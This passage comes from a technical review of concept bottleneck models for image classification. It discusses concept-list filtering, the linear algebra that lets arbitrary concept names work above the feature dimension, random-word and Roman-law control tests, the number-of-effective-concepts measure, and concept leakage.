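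The agent deletes concepts that are active for no class. When two concepts are active for exactly the same classes, it adds up the differences between their averages for each class. If the total is below 0.3, it keeps the concept whose averages have the larger sum and deletes the other. Suppose "hooves" averages 0.9 for horses and 0.8 for deer, and "long neck" averages 0.8 and 0.7. The total difference is 0.2, so the agent keeps "hooves" and deletes "long neck". If a class then has no active concept, or the same active concepts as another class, the agent asks GPT-4o for more concepts.

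On CIFAR-10, the process stopped after four rounds with nine concepts. Jiang and colleagues found that some concepts behaved almost identically even though they had passed an earlier selection step. On CIFAR-100, revising the list raised accuracy from 72.7% to 74.6%. A score for explanation quality rose from 67.9% to 79.3%, but it came from GPT-4-turbo, which is closely related to the model that wrote the concepts.

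Unlike the duplicate filter, the agent can restore a distinction it has lost. However, it averages each concept's scores over images, which gives rare concepts low averages. A concept that gets the maximum score of 1 on one image in 20 and zero on the rest averages 0.05, so the agent deletes it. The agent also uses GPT-4o to check every concept-class pair, which becomes expensive for long lists.

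Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, merge concepts based on their CLIP scores on the training images. They object to separate lists for each class because these repeat concepts, and to a single list for all classes because it lets irrelevant concepts affect predictions. In their model, a merged concept belongs only to the classes for which GPT-4o proposed one of the phrases merged into it. On CIFAR-10, deer and horses share "hooves", while "a beak" belongs only to birds.

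Merging starts with the concept that has the most near-duplicates, so the order of the list matters only in ties. With the three bill phrases, this rule would always keep only "orange-red bill", losing the distinction between orange and red.

The filter merges two concepts if the cosine similarity between their rows of scores exceeds a threshold between 0.9996 and 0.9999, depending on the dataset. The threshold has to be this high because CLIP's scores are mostly positive and close together, so even concepts with opposite patterns can have a high cosine. For example, if one concept scores 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25 on four images and another scores 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, their cosine is 0.976. A difference on only a few images can therefore have very little effect. If two phrases both score 0.20 on every image except one in 1,000, where one phrase scores 0.25, their cosine is 0.99997.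 The filter merges them and loses the rare property that distinguished them.

Merging concepts by behaviour can also hide a shortcut. If "flat bill" and "a lake" always score alike, the filter keeps only one name, and a user who sees "flat bill" cannot tell that the model may be relying on the lake.

Averaged over 11 datasets, Zhao and colleagues' model reached 78.3% accuracy with 545 concepts, while Label-free CBM reached 72.9% with 718. GPT-4o also had example images when it wrote the phrases, so sharing explains only part of the gain. But when only the sharing changed, partial sharing still beat both separate lists and a single pool.

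The labels can also be wrong, because an image counts as showing a concept only if its CLIP score exceeds 0.20 and its class is on the concept's list. If GPT-4o never proposed "a tail" for cats, a cat with a visible tail gets the label "absent". The unit then learns partly to detect the animal's class as well as its tail, which makes leakage more likely.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how many concepts each class could have that no other class used. Accuracy rose sharply when they allowed one instead of none, and levelled off after two. A concept that only one class uses can be what identifies that class, even though it may look expendable in a long list.

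## How many concepts are needed, and whether their names matter

Filtering shortens a concept list but doesn't determine how long it should be. In the Res-CBM paper, Shang and colleagues propose using at least log₂ n concepts for n classes, but fewer than d, the number of features the image network produces. For 200 bird species and a network that outputs 512 features, the range is 8 to 511 concepts. The upper limit matters more, because above it a classifier can be equally accurate whatever its concepts are named.

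### The smallest list that could work

Seven yes-or-no concepts have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, too few to give each of 200 species its own. Eight concepts have 256, which is enough. A linear final layer can identify each species from its combination. To score a species, the layer gives a weight of +1 to every concept the species has and −1 to every concept it lacks, then subtracts the number of concepts the species has from the weighted sum. The species whose combination matches exactly gets the highest score.

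A list of only eight yes-or-no concepts would leave the classifier vulnerable to detector errors. If each concept detector is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight are right on only 66% of photographs. Since 200 of the 256 possible combinations belong to a species, a single mistake usually turns one species into another. With a longer list, species can differ on several concepts, so the classifier can still identify the right one when a score is wrong.

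Eight concepts are also enough only if each applies to a large share of the species, and most concepts are rarer than that. If each concept applied to just two species, two overlapping concepts could separate three species: one with only the first concept, one with only the second and one with both. At that rate, 200 species would need at least 133 concepts. This may partly explain why the Concept Selection Model's accuracy levelled off only at around two concepts per class.

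The lower limit doesn't apply to continuous scores. If all images of a species had the same score v for "red bill", and v differed between species, a linear layer could separate all 200 species with that one concept. With a weight of 2v and a constant of −v² for each species, the layer would give the highest output to the species whose v is closest to the image's score. Almost all of the information in those scores would be leakage, so a short list doesn't guarantee that the names describe what the scores contain.

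Shang and colleagues also propose a measure of efficiency, which rewards accuracy and penalises long lists and long names:

efficiency = 10,000 × accuracy / (number of concepts × average number of letters)

On CIFAR-10, Res-CBM scores 5.09 with 247 short concepts, and LaBo scores 1.12 with 300 longer phrases. A post-hoc CBM with 175 concepts scores 5.11, although its accuracy is 80.4% and Res-CBM's is 88.0%. A classifier that guessed among the ten classes and had "red" as its only concept would score 333, so the measure is useful only for comparing models of similar accuracy.

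### Why names drop out above d

The argument for the upper limit takes a few lines of algebra. Let z be an image's d features and let W be a matrix with one row per concept, so that the concept scores are Wz. A linear probe computes its class scores directly from the features as Az. If W has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent, then the matrix WᵀW has an inverse. The final layer can therefore use the weights

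F = A (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ

and its class scores are

F W z = A (WᵀW)⁻¹ WᵀW z = A z

These are exactly the probe's scores. The final layer has undone the concept layer, and the derivation never uses the concepts' names.

Take two features and a probe that scores "cardinal" as 3z₁ + z₂. The concept list contains "jurisprudence", whose score is z₁ + z₂, and "magistrate", whose score is z₁ − z₂. Weights of 2 and 1 give

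2(z₁ + z₂) + 1(z₁ − z₂) = 3z₁ + z₂

so the model recognises cardinals as well as the probe does and explains them by two legal terms. OpenCBM has the same weakness when it fits phrases to a finished classifier. Here an ordinary CBM can arrive at such weights through training, because they classify well.

Concept lists are often longer than d, the number of features the network outputs. Label-free CBM used 4,505 concepts for ImageNet with a 2,048-feature network, and LaBo used 10,000 concepts for the bird dataset.

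Below d, an arbitrary list loses some information. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, work out how much for a concept layer whose weights are random numbers. For a class with probe weights w, the expected squared error of the best approximation to the probe's score satisfies

error ≤ λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d

where k is the number of concepts and λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. At k = d the error is zero. Accuracy can hold up better than the bound suggests, because a prediction changes only when the wrong class overtakes the right one.

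A well-chosen list can reproduce the probe with far fewer than d concepts. Predictions depend only on the differences between class vectors, and for ten classes these span at most nine dimensions. Nine suitable directions are therefore enough, whatever they are named. Using fewer than d concepts prevents most arbitrary lists from reproducing the probe, but a model can still learn directions that reproduce it.

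A sparse final layer weakens the argument further. If "cardinal" may use only one of the two legal terms, "jurisprudence" with a weight of 2 is a good choice, but it leaves an error of z₁ − z₂. A third word whose score happened to be proportional to 3z₁ + z₂ would remove the error. A longer list is more likely to contain such a word, but only slightly when there are many features. Among 1,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one that best fits a given class vector accounts for about 2% of the vector's squared length, and the best among 10,000 accounts for about 3%.

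### Random words as concepts

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3's descriptions with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. They tested both on the CUB bird dataset, using a version of CLIP with 512-dimensional vectors. With 512 phrases, classification was equally accurate using either list. With 256, the random phrases lost little accuracy, but with 64 they fell far behind GPT-3's descriptions.

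Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combined random colours with "wings". These did worse than random phrases in long lists and better in short ones. Wing colours are much more relevant to birds than random words are, but the phrases' vectors point in similar directions, so each new phrase adds little information. Yan and colleagues suspect that random phrases work because their vectors are almost at right angles to one another, though the algebra above requires only that the vectors be linearly independent.

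Their own method searches for a short list of phrases. It learns a small set of vectors that classify the training images well and lie near CLIP's text vectors, then replaces each with the closest GPT-3 phrase. Eight phrases gave 31.7% accuracy on the birds, 16 gave 48.6% and 32 gave 60.3%. Drawing 32 phrases at random from the same GPT-3 pool gave 40.6%, so the choice of phrases matters a good deal when the list is short.

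The source of the pool mattered much less. A search of phrases that GPT-3 had written for the ImageNet classes, instead of the bird species, gave 60.4% with 32 phrases. ImageNet includes some birds, so some of those phrases may fit the bird species. Still, a good short list evidently doesn't have to come from descriptions of the classes it separates.

### CBM-Suite and the Roman law test

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept list with text that has no plausible connection to the images. One list held words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, and another held 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 lowercase letters. They tested these lists on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features as the image network. The concept layer learned to imitate concept scores from SAIL, a CLIP-type model.

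With a linear concept layer, both lists gave more than 85% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for GPT-3's relevant phrases and 91.3% for the linear probe. The explanations for these accurate predictions included the terms "jurisprudentes" and "hboxpfschan".

Random phrases failed in short lists, so Tapli and colleagues' conclusion is too general when they say that a linear CBM behaves the same way whatever its concepts are. They tested a random list with more phrases than there were features, and in that case the same behavior follows from the algebra.

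CBM-Suite, a set of tools, makes the concept layer non-linear by putting a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, between two linear layers. The final linear layer can then no longer cancel the concept layer with a single matrix. With this change, using a list of irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, and the results with that list varied more over ten training runs.

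This makes accuracy sensitive to the list, but it doesn't ensure that each score measures the concept it is named after. With the irrelevant list, the model still reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes, and the names can't explain that. The scores that the layer learns to imitate are also linear in SAIL's own image features. If the layer imitated enough of these scores perfectly, the final layer could recover those features, and the names would again make no difference. The 25-point drop may therefore come largely from how poorly the network learns to predict the scores of meaningless strings.

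The ReLU also lowers accuracy when the concepts are relevant. To recover some of the lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, training the final layer to match the linear probe's outputs as well as the correct labels. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet100 images classified correctly.

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96 | 90.37 |
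| Non-linear | 82.27 | 85.56 |

The non-linear model remains almost six points below the probe. On Places365 the gap is about 12 points (35.4% against 47.3%). On ImageNet100, using a stronger image network (Perception Encoder) and replacing SAIL with SigLIP nearly closes the gap, with the concept model at 96.1% and the probe at 96.6%.

It isn't clear that the more accurate combinations depend on their concepts to the same degree. Tapli and colleagues report the irrelevant-list test only with SAIL. Of the four models they tried for concept scores, SAIL gave the lowest accuracy with every image network. They also say that distilled models still need to be checked for leakage.

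### Scoring a list before training

CBM-Suite includes a way to compare lists before building a classifier. For each image, it takes the 100 highest concept scores after standardising them, converts them into shares p that add up to 1 with softmax, and computes the entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy is highest, at log 100 = 4.605, when all 100 concepts are equally strong, and low when a few stand out, which Tapli and colleagues take as a sign that the list suits the images. A second version first averages the scores within each class, so that a concept has to distinguish classes and not only images. The table shows the first version. The relevant list is GPT-3's for ImageNet100 and the human-written attributes for CUB.

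| Concept list | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB, SAIL | CUB, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.305 | 4.456 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.553 | 4.542 |

With SAIL, the score works well on ImageNet100. An entropy of 3.660 corresponds to about 39 equally strong concepts, and 4.565 to about 96. With CLIP, which most concept models use, the relevant list and the Roman law list score almost the same on ImageNet100, and the Roman law list scores better than the bird attributes on CUB. Tapli and colleagues advise against using one threshold for all models, but they also describe the score as reliable across models, which these figures contradict.

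They also tried using the score to filter a list that was 75% bird attributes and 25% random strings. Random strings made up 17.9% of the concepts the score removed, compared with 13.7% of those removed blindly. Blind removal should give about 25%, so the comparison is hard to interpret. If the percentages mean what they appear to, more than four-fifths of the concepts the score removed were genuine bird attributes.

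### Counting the concepts behind each class

Srivastava and colleagues control the number of concepts in the final layer instead of changing the concept layer. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in the final layer) / (number of classes)

The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class, so a bird classifier with 1,000 nonzero weights for 200 species has an NEC of 5. "VLG-CBM: Training Concept Bottleneck Models with Vision-Language Guidance" recommends comparing models at that value because a person can read five concepts without much effort. Its training method relaxes the sparsity penalty step by step until the model is close to the target, then deletes the smallest weights to reach it.

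VLG-CBM takes its concept labels from the Grounding DINO detector. It drops any phrase that the detector doesn't find in any training image, which removes many phrases about sounds and habits. It also trains on crops around the detected boxes. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for VLG-CBM and other models at an NEC of 5. In the "random" row, the concept layer consists of untrained random weights with no words attached.

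| Concept layer | CIFAR-10, CLIP | ImageNet, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CUB, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.6 | 18.0 | 25.4 | 41.5 | 68.9 |
| Label-free CBM | 84.1 | 52.9 | 31.4 | 60.3 | 53.5 |
| LaBo | 78.7 | 24.3 | 42.0 | – | – |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 73.2 | 75.8 |

With CLIP, an NEC of 5 separates trained concept layers from random ones quite well, but it fails in the last column, where random weights score 15 points higher than Label-free CBM and come within seven points of VLG-CBM. The network there had already learned to tell the species apart, as in Debole and colleagues' bird tests. Its features probably form one tight cluster per species, and a few arbitrary measurements are enough to distinguish tight clusters. Limiting the number of concepts can't show whether they mean anything if the features already separate the species.

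Yan and colleagues' method scored only 3.6% on CUB in the same comparison, below the random layer. Its final layer connects every concept to every class, so an NEC of 5 limits it to five concepts in total. Five yes-or-no concepts can separate at most 32 classes, and separating CUB's bird classes takes at least eight concepts. A sparse model with the same NEC can still use hundreds of concepts across all the classes. The low score therefore reflects how NEC treats the two designs more than the quality of Yan and colleagues' phrases.

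NEC is more convincing as a measure of whether an explanation is complete. Many papers show only the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction. Srivastava and colleagues kept the five largest weights for each bird species and deleted the rest. This changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, so a short list of concepts often omits some that determined the prediction. The same deletion changed 0.12% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5.

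A low NEC doesn't remove leakage that comes from the concept labels. VLG-CBM uses the detector to check only the phrases listed for an image's own class and marks every other phrase as absent, so its units can learn the class along with the concept, as in Zhao and colleagues' model. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that VLG-CBM leaks for this reason.

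Shi and colleagues label images in a similar way with another detector, and they checked how often the automatic "absent" label is wrong. People reviewed concepts that scored highly on an image although the detector had not been queried about them, and judged 72.9% of these concepts to be present. The overall error rate is probably much lower because the sample included only high-scoring concepts, but these are the cases in which training penalizes a correct detection.

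### Rereading OpenCBM's concept counts

The same algebra suggests another interpretation of an experiment with OpenCBM. Tan and colleagues rewrote their trained bird classifier using increasingly large random samples of LaBo's 10,000 phrases and dropped the unnamed residual. They attribute the rise in accuracy to the added concepts and take its levelling off as a sign that the pool is redundant.

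OpenCBM used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions. The sample sizes range from about half to about twice that number. If the phrases were random directions, k of them would on average leave a fraction 1 − k/1,024 of each class vector's squared length unexplained. The last column of the table shows this fraction, scaled to match the first row.

| Phrases | Accuracy (%) | Reported error | Error expected from random directions |
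|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44.1 | 287.7 | 287.7 |
| 600 | 61.1 | 232.7 | 232.8 |
| 800 | 64.0 | 138.1 | 123.0 |
| 1,000 | 80.3 | 68.1 | 13.2 |
| 2,000 | 82.9 | 32.4 | 0 |

Up to 800 phrases, the error falls about as fast as it would for meaningless directions. Accuracy comes close to the full classifier's 83.3% at 1,000 phrases, when there are nearly as many phrases as dimensions. This suggests that the rise depends more on how many dimensions the phrases span than on what they mean. Tan and colleagues didn't test this, and five sample sizes are too few to establish it.

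The last two rows depart from the formula. With 2,000 independent phrases, the error should be zero. Many of LaBo's phrases describe similar plumage, so they probably aren't fully independent. Alternatively, the fitting procedure may have stopped before reaching the exact solution. If similarity is the reason, random words might do better than bird descriptions here, as they did against the coloured wings.

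The same reading applies to the yellow-breasted chat, whose accuracy rose sharply when the list grew from three phrases per class to five, or from 600 to 1,000 phrases for 200 species. The added phrases included "beautiful yellow color", which fits the bird, but also "legs are covered in black hair". The original ones included "small, black and white spider" and "widow is slightly flattened". Presumably the language model mistook the chuck-will's-widow, a nocturnal bird, for a spider, but phrases about spiders fill dimensions as well as phrases about birds do.

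An easy, direct test would be to repeat the experiment with equal numbers of random words or Roman law terms and see whether accuracy rises in the same way.

### Vocabulary size when only five concepts count

Shi and colleagues varied the number of concepts in a model to which the algebra doesn't directly apply. Their Multimodal CBM sets negative concept scores to zero and adds up only the five largest contributions to each class, so no single matrix can undo the concept layer.

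They shortened the list in three ways. The first ranked concepts by their average link to the class names, kept the highest-ranked and retrained the model. The second retrained the model on a random sample of the concepts, which were still relevant phrases. The third deleted the lowest-ranked concepts from the finished model without retraining. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

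| Dataset | Concepts | Ranked, retrained | Random sample, retrained | Ranked, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 500 | 69.3 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.5 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet | 4,751 (all) | 81.7 | – | – |
| CUB | 50 | 38.6 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| CUB | 100 | 48.1 | 24.3 | 18.8 |
| CUB | 200 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| CUB | 370 (all) | 76.5 | – | – |

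Deleting 2,751 concepts from the finished ImageNet model did not change its accuracy. On the birds, accuracy kept rising as concepts were added, up to the full list. That list has fewer than two concepts per species, while the full ImageNet list has almost five per class, so Shi and colleagues may have used too few concepts for the birds. Telling similar species apart also requires more specific concepts. The small vocabularies that AnyBottle built for everyday objects are therefore a poor guide to how many concepts a bird or medical classifier needs.

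Ranking helps most when the list is very short. With 50 bird concepts, 45% of the images have at least one concept from the ranked list, compared with 23% for the random sample. At 200 concepts, the random sample covers slightly more images (85% against 83%) and gives higher accuracy, because the ranking tends to discard concepts that matter for only one or two species.

### What accuracy can show about a vocabulary

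When a classifier uses a long list of concepts, high accuracy is almost no evidence that the concept names are right, because a long list of Roman law terms, which are unrelated to the images, can produce it too. This also applies to open vocabularies, such as phrases added to OpenCBM until its accuracy recovers.

Accuracy is more informative when each class uses few concepts and a random concept layer does much worse under the same limit. Such a large margin shows that training has found directions suited to the classes, but it reveals little about the choice of words. When Cagliyan and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's whole concept list with their own and kept the number of effective concepts (NEC) at 5, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB.

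A drop in accuracy is also useful evidence. If a shorter concept list lowers bird classification accuracy by 20 points, it is missing something the classifier needed, but you can't tell from the drop alone whether that was a meaningful concept or a direction that leaked the species.

Researchers have to test separately whether names matter. Shi and colleagues raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each image, and accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. When they shuffled the labels, so that the same number of increases went to the wrong concepts, accuracy fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on birds. The units therefore correspond to their labels. But those labels come only from the list for the image's true class, so the correct increases also give the model information about the answer.

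In a second test, Shi and colleagues showed GPT-4o the images that most activated each of 60 bird concepts, alongside random images. It picked out the right group 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It judged that the name fitted 66.7% of the top images and 30.8% of the random ones. The names are therefore informative, but by GPT-4o's judgment, a third of the top images don't show the named concept.

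Skirzyński and colleagues directly measure how much several concept models leak information about the class (concept-task leakage) and between concepts (interconcept leakage). An ordinary CBM scored 0.052 for concept-task leakage and 0.012 for interconcept leakage. ProbCBM, a probabilistic version, scored higher on both, at 0.108 and 0.041.

A model called ECBM had the lowest leakage scores, 0.002 and 0.000, because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. The concepts therefore play no part in the decision and cannot leak information into it.
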